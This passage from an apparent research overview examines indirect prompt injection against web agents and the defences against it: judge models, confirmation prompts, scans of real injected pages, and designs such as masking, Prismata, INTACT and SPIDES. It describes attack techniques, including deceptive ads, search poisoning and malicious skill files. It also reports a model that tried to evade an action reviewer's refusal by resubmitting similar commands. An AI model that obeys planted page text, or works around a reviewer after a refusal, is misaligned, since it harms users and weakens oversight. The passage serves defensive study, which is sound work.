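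How far this applies to Eve depends on what she can observe. She can't read the scores of a commercial product's filter, so she has to test her attacks on the product itself. Each test takes time and perhaps money, and the developer might notice an account that keeps feeding its agent hostile pages. Rate limits and account bans can therefore help protect a defence that unlimited testing would defeat. They don't help when the detector is public and she can run it on her own computer.

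### A judge that doesn't read the page

In another approach, which Chrome's critic follows, a judge model approves or rejects each action without reading the page. Eve's instruction gets past the judge only if the resulting action looks reasonable to a model that hasn't read her review.

This works well against theft in the bow-tie errand, because posting a reply with Alice's card number or resetting her password has nothing to do with buying a tie. The judge would also have good grounds to stop the Comet attack at its first step, since summarising a Reddit page doesn't require opening an account page. But if Eve's review persuades the agent to buy her own overpriced tie, adding that tie to the cart fits the errand. The judge can't detect that it's the wrong tie without the reviews, which it doesn't have.

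Keeping page content out of the judge's input is also difficult. The action click(60) doesn't show what the agent is clicking, so the harness has to describe element 60 to the judge. If it uses the label from the page, and the element is a link in a seller's listing, the seller has written part of the judge's input. A commenter can do the same if the agent types text copied from their comment. The harness could withhold the typed text, but then the judge couldn't detect a card number in a reply.

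Published evidence for this kind of judge is limited. Google gave no success rates for Chrome's critic when it announced the design. Anthropic's result of zero in 129 scenarios came from a system with both an action classifier and probes that check what the model reads, so it doesn't show how much either contributed.

A refusal must also hold when the agent tries again. OpenAI studied this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model can block certain commands. Each test began just after Auto-review had refused an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by submitting a very similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. Astra made no such attempts. These tests included no injected instructions. If an attacker urged the agent to keep trying, a reviewing model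 that makes random errors would be more likely to approve the action at least once, just as the model it protects is more likely to fail under repeated attacks. The harness therefore needs to limit retries after a refusal.

### Asking the user

The last defence is for the agent to stop and ask the user. OpenAI measured how much this helps in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Some agents received a written policy on when to get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

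The policy reduced the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which was already more careful. It helped most with purchases. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while its rate of data leaks fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's leak rate hardly changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. An agent can easily recognise that it should ask for confirmation before a purchase, but it may not realise that an ordinary message or form entry gives away something private.

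These tests measured accidents and poor judgement, with no attacker on the page, so the policy probably does worse under attack. The policy is an instruction to the model, which decides whether a step requires approval. If Eve's text has already influenced the model, it may also influence that decision. On the city-guide site, the wording of the user's own request was enough to change Operator's decision. A harness can avoid this problem by asking for approval at fixed points that ordinary code recognises, such as any form submission, but the user then has to answer many more questions.

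Confirmation prompts become less useful as their number grows. Suppose an agent asks for approval five times per task, and in one task out of 1,000, one of those requests results from an attack. Only one prompt in 5,000 is then dangerous, and a user who has approved thousands of harmless ones has little reason to read the next one closely. Leaving routine approvals to a classifier, as Anthropic's auto mode does, reduces the number of prompts, but the user doesn't see the classifier's mistakes.

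A confirmation prompt's content matters as much as its frequency. Alice will probably notice her card number if the harness shows her the exact reply her agent is about to post, but she will probably say yes if the prompt only mentions continuing on shopping.com. Comet's user would have had a fair chance to stop that attack if a prompt had requested permission to open Gmail in the middle of a Reddit summary, because opening Gmail had so little to do with the task.

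Confirmation prompts are weakest when the harmful action is the kind the user asked for. A prompt to buy a navy silk bow tie for $24 is accurate even if the tie is counterfeit. When Alice asks her agent to clear spam from the forum, she has to read each post herself to judge whether to approve its deletion, which is the work she gave the agent.

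## Are attackers doing this on the open web?

People have planted instructions for language models on thousands of public web pages. Most did so on sites they run, and much of the text is a prank or an attempt to keep AI systems away. Researchers have found far fewer instructions in comments and forum posts. None of the searches below documented a case of someone losing money or data because a web agent followed a planted instruction.

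### Searches of archived pages

The broadest evidence comes from a Google study published in April 2026. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each snapshot. It first used software to find pages with phrases common in prompt injections, then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's ordinary text. People checked the results. The archive includes blogs, forums and comment sections, but it lacks most social media because it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers.

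Google found pranks, guidance on summarising a page, promotion of businesses and attempts to drive AI systems away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete a computer's files. Most of the destructive ones seemed to come from individual site authors who were experimenting or joking. Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind security researchers published in 2025.

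The number of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but the number would triple in a year if it kept growing at that rate.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. This is a lower bound because the method misses text inside images, most other languages, any instruction that uses none of the phrases, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents.

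### Who wrote the text

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted these injections by who had placed them:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user who wrote a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Someone like Eve couldn't have placed most of the operators' injections, because more than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that visitors can't write.

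The other two groups, about 19% of the total, wrote on sites they didn't run, so they are third parties, though not necessarily attackers. For example, some recruiters plant instructions in application forms to catch applicants who let an AI system fill them in.

User comments with injections appeared on about one page in 9.4 million. The rate must be higher among pages that accept comments, since many pages in the archive don't. The scan also provides little evidence about social media, where strangers write most of the text.

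Few of the injections resemble Eve's. Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce garbage, and only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of the 13 targeted the system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. At most 13 injections in the collection, or fewer than 0.1%, could therefore be attempts by commenters to steal data.

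The researchers then tested whether the planted text works. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages, in four formats, and asked for a summary of each. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes clues that the instruction was hidden. Commercial closed models complied in 5 of 800 runs. Summarizing a page involves no clicking or typing, so these rates don't show how often a web agent would carry out a harmful action.

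### What security companies found

Three security companies have published examples from live sites. All three sell products that they say block such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But they name the sites and show the injected code, so others can check that it exists. They don't report how many pages they examined, so their examples can't show how common such code is.

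*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes twelve cases found in the company's monitoring data. One page instructed agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 injections meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. Unit 42 says attackers are now using the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

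Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten results from a Forcepoint search that began with four common trigger phrases. They include attempts to delete files and to obtain an API key, which is a password-like code for using a service. Four were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display, not comments posted by readers. Five were hidden in other ways, such as in the page's metadata or in text one pixel high. Someone who can only post on a site normally can't hide text in any of these ways. The tenth was visible in a card on the page, so either the owner or a contributor could have written it.

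Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. People copy well-known phrases, and a search for those phrases will find pages that resemble one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the reports from Google and Forcepoint and concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

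The best evidence of an organised effort, though a small one, is Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), which describes two campaigns run from the attackers' own sites. In the first, a site posed as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. The second used an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that told models to rank the fake site first.

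Zscaler tested the payment scam on an agent that could browse and make payments, running it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had told the agent to operate independently, so a product that asks the user before each purchase could have stopped all four payments. The 4-in-26 result also depends on which models Zscaler chose, some of them old, so it doesn't estimate how likely a typical agent is to pay.

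In Zscaler's test, whether a model accepted the false DeBank site depended on what else it could read. No model accepted the site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

The attacker in the payment campaign also posted on GitHub, where anyone can publish code. Ten repositories there each linked to one of the fraudulent sites, similar to the Reddit lure that Li and colleagues tested. This shows that real attackers use public posts to support such attacks, but the hidden instructions that Zscaler describes were on the attacker's own sites.

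The companies' examples also overlap, so adding up the cases would count some attacks twice. The running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists, and the $5,000 PayPal request appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's.

### Evidence of victims

The cryptocurrency address in the payment scam Zscaler described had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the address in earlier attacks, so the payments aren't evidence that an agent fell for this scam.

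The closest report to a real victim is TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (October 2026). It describes a file that the company Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file had a name that coding agents treat as a source of instructions, and its text told them to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to signed-in accounts. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company suspects that a compromised website put the file there but couldn't confirm this. An attacker who can only post comments on a site normally can't make it download a file to a visitor's computer.

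Attackers have also published harmful instructions in public collections of add-ons for agents. One kind of add-on is an *agent skill*, a package of instructions that a user adds to an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study of 542,207 software components by Ox Security, another vendor. Of the skills that Ox had flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation of an agent's tools. The attacker only needs to be able to publish a skill, but the user has to install it, whereas Alice's agent finds Eve's review by itself.

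Criminal interest may be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

The lack of confirmed victims may not mean that no attacks have succeeded, because a successful attack can be hard to recognise. In the site's records, it looks like an ordinary action by the user, who may later blame a strange payment on a stolen password. An investigator would need the agent's history and a copy of the page from the time of the attack, but the attacker may have since deleted the page.

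### How planted text reaches an agent

Malicious text does harm only if an agent opens the page, so an attacker has to attract agents to it. The sites in Zscaler's report used *search poisoning*, which means filling a page with terms that raise its rank in chosen searches. The fake documentation site targeted searches about installing a particular package and fixing its errors. The attacker had invented the package, so the site had few legitimate pages to outrank.

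An attacker can instead comment on an established site, in a discussion that already ranks well in search results for a common question. The comment then reaches agents without any search poisoning. Busy threads attract more agents, but they also have more human readers who might report the comment.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, although rates for job listings and shopping were relatively high even on some popular sites. These rates include injections by the sites' own operators, so they don't isolate the effect of moderation.

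An attacker can also buy advertising. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdInject* on agents that ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, all now old models. Their ad consisted only of text and a link, and the attacker knew neither the model nor the user's task. In the text, they claimed that the ad was blocking content the agent needed and offered a button to close it. The button actually led to the advertiser's page, and the researchers counted any click on it as a success.

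On a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, the GPT-4o agent clicked the attacker's advertisement in 73 to 94% of runs, depending on how it observed the page, and the Claude 3.7 agent did so in 38 to 67%. Neither agent ever clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement or one that crudely commanded it to abandon the task. GPT-4o clicked a false virus warning in 21% of runs, and Claude 3.7 in 1%. The attacker's advertisement worked better because it presented the click as a step in the user's task.

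When Wang and colleagues reduced the advertisement from 8% of the screen to 4%, GPT-4o's click rate fell from 94% to 38%. General warnings to ignore advertisements left the rate above 92%. A warning about the exact "close" button reduced the rate to 57% when placed in the user's request, but only to 89% when placed in the system prompt. Agents completed their original tasks about as often as before, so a user might not notice the click.

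These click rates probably overstate what a real advertiser could achieve. The researchers used a mock advertising server, so no advertising network could reject the text. The server also inserted the advertisement directly into the page. Real networks often deliver advertisements in a separate frame, which a harness can withhold from the model. And a click only takes the agent to the attacker's page, where the attacker still has to get the agent to do something harmful.

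### What moderation can remove

A platform can delete a malicious comment, but agents may read it first. If λ agents read the comment each hour, each follows it with probability p, and moderators remove it after t hours, the expected number of successful attacks is

λ × t × p

If 20 agents an hour read a comment and the attack succeeds on 1% of them, a comment that stays up for a day produces 20 × 24 × 0.01 = 4.8 successes on average. If moderators remove it after an hour, the average falls to 0.2. A monthly archive will miss most comments that last only an hour, so the 220 injections found in user comments are mostly ones that moderators hadn't removed, and people may have posted many more.

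Checking comments before publication avoids this delay. A filter for familiar phrases would catch most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, partly because they used such phrases to find them. It would also block innocent text. In their Common Crawl search, 57% of the matches were not injections, often because the page was discussing the technique. A shop could accept this, since few people discuss prompt injection in product reviews, but a security forum would lose much of its legitimate discussion.

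A language model can judge context better than a phrase filter, but it also has to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to injection. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found targeted this kind of reviewer. A platform can limit the danger by letting the model only approve or reject posts. A successful injection could then get a bad post published, but it couldn't make the model do anything else.

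Attacks worded like ordinary advice are harder to moderate. For example, the comment that led Do Browser into a video meeting could look to a moderator like a clumsy invitation. Moderators also can't remove pages that the attacker owns. GitHub can delete the ten repositories in Zscaler's report, but the sites they link to would stay online, and agents could still reach them through any search engine that still listed them.

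## Can the boundary be drawn inside the page?

Eve's review and the shop's "Reply" button share an origin, so a boundary between sites can't separate them. That would take a boundary inside the page, with the shop's own controls on one side and strangers' text on the other. In 2026, several research teams proposed ways to draw one.

Agents that use ordinary software tools are easier to defend. A command such as send_email(recipient, subject, body) states its effect, so a program can check the recipient before the email goes out. The effect of a web agent's click(60) depends on the page. Villa and Tan call this the *web entanglement problem*. A defence has to read the page to learn what its controls do, but the page also contains the attacker's text. If the defence uses a model to read the page, Eve can write her review to manipulate that model instead of the agent.

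### Hiding strangers' text

In *Untrusted Content Masking*, the design by Nikolić and colleagues, the site's owner marks every element that holds content the owner can't vouch for. Before the agent receives the page, a script replaces each marked element with a placeholder. Part of the bow-tie page would then look like this:

```
57  heading  "Customer reviews"
58  text     "id: review-text:0"
59  text     "id: review-text:1"
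60  button   "Reply"
```

The agent can tell that there are two reviews and where they are, but Eve's words never enter its input. The script also masks marked elements that appear after the page has loaded. Because the script changes the page itself, it also protects agents that work from screenshots.

Alice wants the best-reviewed tie, so her agent still needs to know what the reviews say. It can ask a *quarantined model*, a separate model that reads the hidden text but can't take any action. The exchange works as follows:

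1. The agent picks one placeholder, writes a question and chooses a type of answer: yes/no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one item from a list. It sets the permitted range for a number and writes the options for a list.
2. The harness gives the quarantined model the question and the text of that one element.
3. The quarantined model writes a short explanation and an answer.
4. Ordinary code checks that the answer has the right type. It discards the explanation and passes the answer to the agent.

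The agent might ask the quarantined model whether Eve's review is positive and receive "true". Nikolić and colleagues assume that Eve's text can take over the quarantined model completely, but she can still only choose between "true" and "false", and neither is an instruction to post a card number. If the agent asks for a choice from a list, she can only pick from options that the agent wrote without having read her text. The harness allows at most five questions per element and ten options per list, and the agent's instructions forbid it to extract hidden text letter by letter. Eve can still return a false answer of the right type, which may mislead the agent about the tie.

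To test the design in ordinary use, the researchers built ten websites with 100 tasks and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on them. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

They also tested agents on 41 kinds of task in a working copy of GitLab. Four of these needed free text from strangers, such as a contributor's name, which none of the permitted types can carry. For such tasks, the harness can let the quarantined model return text if the user approves it after seeing the question, the original content and the proposed answer. With this option, the agents did as well as undefended ones. However, security in these tasks then depends on the user reading carefully.

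Nikolić and colleagues tested the defence on WASP, whose attacks come from strangers' posts. The original attacks no longer worked on their agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers made them stronger. They gave the malicious GitLab issues more plausible titles and changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the issue description before it could choose a reply. They also had another model revise attacks that failed, which produced new text for three of the twelve attacker goals.

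The strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the undefended agent, 8% against an agent with a warning in its prompt, and 0% against an agent protected by masking. The 0% was predictable, since an agent can't follow attacker text it never receives. It mainly confirms that the masking worked as intended when every label was correct.

The researchers then mislabelled one element, the issue description containing the attack, as trusted, and the attack success rate rose to 6%. They suggest that it stayed below the undefended rate because the agent's instructions still warned about malicious content, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The reported averages and spreads fit three runs of twelve attacks, which would mean six successes in 36 attempts without a defence, three with the warning and two with the labelling mistake. The mistake still removed the guarantee, because it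 let the attacker's text reach the agent.

### Judging a control from its path

*Prismata*, the design by Villa and Tan, doesn't ask the site's owner for labels. It uses the DOM, in which every control has a *critical path*, the chain of elements that leads from the top of the tree to that control. The path to the "Reply" button under Eve's review might be:

```
page > main > section "Customer reviews" > div class="review-card" > button "Reply"
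```

Eve's text is in another branch of the same card, so it isn't on this path. Prismata uses a model to decide whether the task needs the control. The model receives Alice's request and the path, but nothing else from the page. This step, called the *action gate*, should allow "Add to cart" and block "Reply" and "Account settings". Eve can't influence these decisions because the model never receives her review.

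Sometimes a stranger's text lies on the path, as when a control sits inside a profile section that also contains a display name. Prismata handles this with *Biba parsing*, named after a 1977 framework for data integrity. Another model follows the path from the top, one level at a time, and labels each level by who wrote it before receiving the next. The options are the site's developers, its users, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, and an outside company. Once the model labels a level as a stranger's, everything below inherits that label and the model reads no further. It can often do this before reaching the stranger's text, because developers tend to put a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card" above it.

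If e is a control, its final permission is the lower of the two results:

capability(e) = min(gate(e), Biba(e))

An attacker therefore has to mislead both checks to unlock a control. A third model, which receives only Alice's request, decides which authors' content the task requires. Prismata removes the reviews from the observation if she wants to cancel a subscription, but leaves them in as read-only if she wants the best-reviewed tie. Ordinary code enforces these decisions and rejects any click on a disabled element.

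Prismata therefore lets Alice's agent read Eve's instruction, whereas masking would hide it. The agent might try to obey, but its click on "Reply" would fail.

The remaining weak point is a control that has a stranger's text on its path, with no earlier clue that a stranger wrote it. To measure how common this is, Villa and Tan examined 5,664 pages, half from Common Crawl and half from recorded browsing tasks. Their summary describes the sample as more than 1,500 popular sites, although the Common Crawl half alone covers 2,832 domains. Language models marked the strangers' content and looked for clues that came before it.

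The models found 90,408 paths to strangers' content. Of these, 1,086 (1.2%) led to a control, and 94 (0.10%) did so without an earlier clue. In 79 of those 94 cases, the control was an ordinary link, which the researchers consider low-risk because opening a page on a well-built site shouldn't change anything. The remaining 15 cases are 0.017% of all the paths.

The percentages are this small partly because most strangers' text has no control beneath it. Of the 1,086 paths that led to a control, 8.7% had no earlier clue, and an attacker can look for a site where this happens. Even on such a site, the attacker's text could influence only decisions about controls whose paths contain it, so it couldn't unlock the account settings elsewhere on the page.

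The main attack test used GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was finished, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task success rate from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

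These results apply better to advertisers than to commenters, who can't create pop-ups. Villa and Tan counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content, so the undefended rate of 85.5% isn't the share of attacks that would have stolen something. They also ran a small WASP test, which is closer to Eve's situation. In the end-to-end runs, one of 42 attacks succeeded without Prismata and none succeeded with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate test, adaptive versions of the three types of pop-up attack failed on all 20 tasks each. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17% for each type.

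Prismata raised the cost of 20 tasks by 47%, from $1.105 to $1.623. Reusing many labels on similar pages limited the increase. Model requests took about 2.5 times as long in total, but some run at the same time, so the user's wait may not grow by as much.

### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal's design, *INTACT*, records where each element came from and prevents one element's text from influencing decisions about another.

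Browsers don't keep the first kind of record, so anything an advertiser's script adds to the shop's page counts as the shop's. INTACT runs its own script before any of the page's scripts to monitor the functions that create or change elements. At each call, it looks up which company's script is running. INTACT counts an element as third-party if it is in another company's frame, or if another company's script created or changed it. When INTACT can't identify the script, it treats the change as untrusted.

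In September 2026, Iqbal tested this on the landing pages of 1,270 popular sites. On an average page, the browser attributed 10% of elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7% to them. Across all the pages, the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, and 86% of pages had at least one element misattributed this way.

These elements were often ones an agent might use. Among third-party elements, the browser's attribution missed 90.3% of those an agent could type into and 92.2% of those that could submit a form. Chrome's plan to withhold unrelated frames from the model wouldn't exclude third-party elements that are in the site's own document. However, the 58.7% includes elements that the site created and another company's script only altered, for instance by attaching code that responds to a click. These altered elements don't necessarily contain another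 company's words.

INTACT identifies companies by domain name, which causes two kinds of error. It counts Sam's Club's image server as a third party because the server has a different domain. It would probably also treat an analytics company's script as the site's own if the script came from the site's domain, an arrangement the Web Almanac found to be increasingly common.

The second part of the design is *virtual isolation*. For each element, the planning model receives the user's request, that element's own code and text, and a log of the steps decided so far. The log contains no text from other elements. The model can choose to click, type, select an option or do nothing, and INTACT's code applies the choice to the current element only. The harness then checks that the element allows the action. It rejects a click on a paragraph that isn't part of a link or button, regardless of the paragraph's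 text. It also asks the user before it acts on any third-party element.

Some pages have thousands of elements, so INTACT first divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters and has the model choose the most relevant one. An attacker's text can influence that choice and make the task fail, but the model can't propose actions at this step.

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model, gpt-6-luna, to follow injected instructions. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed the attack on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks got past the planner. The two rates measure different outcomes, because the conventional agent would carry out the attacker's step, while INTACT's harness would at most ask the user to approve it.

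Isolation worked best against *outbound* attacks, which tell the agent to act on some other element. Of these, 8 of 545 got through. The other attacks were *inbound*, which try to make the agent use the attacker's own field or button. Of these, 132 of 546 got through. In most of those 132, the agent proposed clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form, and a user might well approve that click. The conventional planner copied the page data the attacker wanted in 345 of the inbound attacks. INTACT's planner never did, because the call that handled the attacker's field didn't contain the data.

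Consent requests would be fairly rare in ordinary use. INTACT would have asked for approval on 112 of the 1,091 tasks, and 58 of those involved a cookie or consent dialog. The median cost per task was low at 0.45 cents, although this was 2.1 times that of the conventional planner. INTACT's planner was also 34 times slower, with a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not implemented it.

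He reports that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks, the share on which a judging model rated only the conventional planner's choice of elements as suitable. The true share could be higher, because the model gave no verdict on about a third of the plans and nobody carried out any of the plans. The model also rated 10% of INTACT's plans as inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's. INTACT's planner can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't work out for Alice which of several ties has the best reviews.

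### A review that the shop itself delivers

The shop stores Eve's review in a database, and its server inserts the review into the page's HTML. INTACT assigns elements that arrive in the HTML, rather than being created by a script, to the owner of the document. It therefore treats the review as the shop's content, not as third-party content. Iqbal assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own responses and scripts deliver.

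The result is the same if the shop's own script loads the reviews later. In one of Iqbal's examples, a comparison site's script fetches text from insurers and displays it, and INTACT treats the text as the site's own. He explains that INTACT could trace such text to its source but doesn't yet. INTACT therefore marks Eve's review as the shop's content either way, and the harness doesn't ask Alice before acting on it. Chow and colleagues instead treat anything a site's users wrote as untrusted, even if it arrives through the site's own programming interface.

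All the attacks in INTACT's benchmark were in third-party content, so the finding that each one leads at most to a consent request doesn't apply to comments. But isolation and the check on what an element can do don't depend on who wrote the element. The outbound tests give some idea of how well these two defenses would work alone. The planner reached 523 of these attacks, and 96.0% of them led to no step. Another 2.5% led it to mark text as relevant without acting. In the remaining 1.5%, it proposed a click on the attacker's note, which the harness would reject because the note is plain text.

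A plain-text review should have just as little effect. The call that decides about the "Reply" button doesn't include Eve's review, so she can't use the review to make the agent post Alice's card number.

Links in reviews would be more dangerous. The harness permits clicks on links, so Eve could write a link whose text persuades the planner to click it. Iqbal discusses a similar link from a third party and relies on the consent request to stop it. But if the shop's server delivered the link, the harness would click it without requesting consent. The agent would then be on Eve's site, where her forms count as first-party content. Iqbal excludes attackers who own the site and attacks that span several pages. Isolation would still keep data from Alice's account page out of Eve's form, but every call includes Alice's request, so a card number in the request could end up in the form.

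The other two designs don't depend on how the review arrived. Masking hides the review if the shop has marked its review section. Prismata can recognise it from the heading or class name above it. If that fails, the action gate can still block "Reply" and "Account settings".

The designs differ more when the task includes the harmful action. Suppose Alice asks her agent to remove spam from her forum, and Eve posts a comment instructing it to delete someone else's post. Prismata has to leave the posts readable and the "delete" buttons working, so Eve's comment can still cause the agent to delete the other post. With masking, the agent queries the quarantined model about each post separately, and the model starts afresh each time, so Eve's comment can influence only the answer about itself. INTACT also keeps Eve's text away from the decision about the other post, but it couldn't do the job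 properly because its planner doesn't have a post's text when deciding whether to click that post's "delete" button.

### Who supplies the labels

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, describe a fourth design, which also relies on labels from the site's owner. SPIDES hides untrusted text behind variables, but the agent can choose to reveal it. After that, the harness asks the user before the agent clicks, submits a form or navigates on a site where the user may have an account. The four designs compare as follows:

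| Design | Source of the labels | Eve's review on the shop's page | If nobody identifies the review as a stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | The site's owner, or a model that receives the page without its text | Hidden | The agent reads it and can use every control |
| Prismata | Models that read the path to each element | Read-only, or removed if the task doesn't need it | The agent reads it, but the action gate can still block controls |
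| INTACT | A record of which company's script made or changed each element | Treated as the shop's | This is already the normal case, and only isolation and the check on actions protect Alice |
| SPIDES | The site's owner | Hidden until the agent reveals it | The agent reads it as trusted text |

Nikolić and colleagues argue that site owners are well placed to provide labels because they know which parts of their pages display users' content. The researchers needed only 15 to 30 selectors per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. A selector is a rule that matches elements by features such as their tag or class, so one rule can cover every review on a site.

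Iqbal replies that owners can't label everything, because other companies' scripts add and change elements while the page is open. He also doubts that sites will cooperate, as he does with agent sitemaps. His first objection is strong for advertisements and embedded services but weaker for reviews, since the shop's developers built the part of the page that displays them.

Many owners won't supply labels, at least at first, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a model could supply them instead. They replaced each piece of text with a note of its length, so the model received the structure of the page but none of its words. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for selectors that would cover the strangers' content, and compared the results with labels made by hand. The model missed none of the element types that held strangers' content on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. It also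 masked some of the sites' own content unnecessarily.

Iqbal thinks that using a model to assign labels brings back the original problem, because security again depends on the model's judgement. This is only partly true here, since Eve can't persuade a model that never receives her words. But the model can still make ordinary mistakes, and the WASP test showed that one wrong label can be enough to let an attack through.

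Villa and Tan prefer inferred labels because asking developers to annotate their pages wouldn't cover the many smaller sites. To check their models, they had an expert label 20 page states by hand, which took about an hour each. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the expert on 98.7% of the elements it allowed. At that rate, if the model allowed 300 elements on a page, the expert would have restricted about four of them. The model also blocked 17% of the elements the expert allowed, which makes tasks harder to complete.

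They also object to strictly separating the model that reads strangers' text from the one that acts, because they think a web agent often has to read the surrounding page to decide what to click. Masking partly meets this objection because the agent still receives the shop's own text and the layout. But the agent needs the user's approval to read a full review, while an agent behind Prismata doesn't.

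Iqbal also criticizes both masking and Prismata for still giving the rest of the page to one model after restricting the strangers' content. Any hostile text that the labels miss can therefore influence decisions about the whole page. INTACT's isolation avoids this, but it also prevents the planner from comparing two reviews.

In SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues agree with the masking paper that labels should come from the site's owner. The lead author of SPIDES was also one of the two lead authors of masking, so the paper is partly a revision of his own work. SPIDES criticises masking because it does nothing to protect private data and because a false answer from the quarantined model can still influence what the agent does next. It therefore gives each element two labels, one for whether the owner can vouch for it and one for who may read it. A saved card number, for instance, might be readable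 only by the user and the shop.

Zverev and colleagues compared the defences on 28 linked test websites. They let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had received untrusted text. Between 4.6 and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against masking, and none succeeded against SPIDES. Depending on the model, SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, more than masking did with any of the five models tested. Every element on the websites came correctly labelled, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an owner mislabels one.

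SPIDES could be sensitive to labelling mistakes. To save site owners work, it treats every unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a shop adds a new section for customer questions and forgets to label it, the agent treats whatever strangers write there as the shop's own text.

The owner's labels and INTACT's record of scripts cover content from different strangers, so a harness could use both. It would treat an element as untrusted if the owner had marked it or another company's script had written it. Iqbal suggests that other defences could build on his record in this way. On the bow-tie page, the owner's label would cover Eve's review, and the record would cover an advertiser's "Buy now" button. If a site's owner supplied no labels, neither would cover its reviews, and the agent would still need a model to infer the labels.

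## Can the agent fix its plan before it reads the page?

Masking and Prismata both let the agent choose its next step after each page loads, but limit how strangers' text can influence that choice. In a stricter design, a model writes a complete program from Alice's request alone, before any page loads, and ordinary software then runs it on the site. Text from the site can fill the program's variables or determine which of its prepared branches runs, but it can't add an action, because no model is choosing actions by then.

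### From documented tools to web pages

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applied this idea to agents that work through documented software tools. As Foerster and colleagues describe it, a privileged model writes the plan as code without seeing any outside content, and an interpreter runs the code. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a file, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value. CaMeL also restricts which data each tool may receive.

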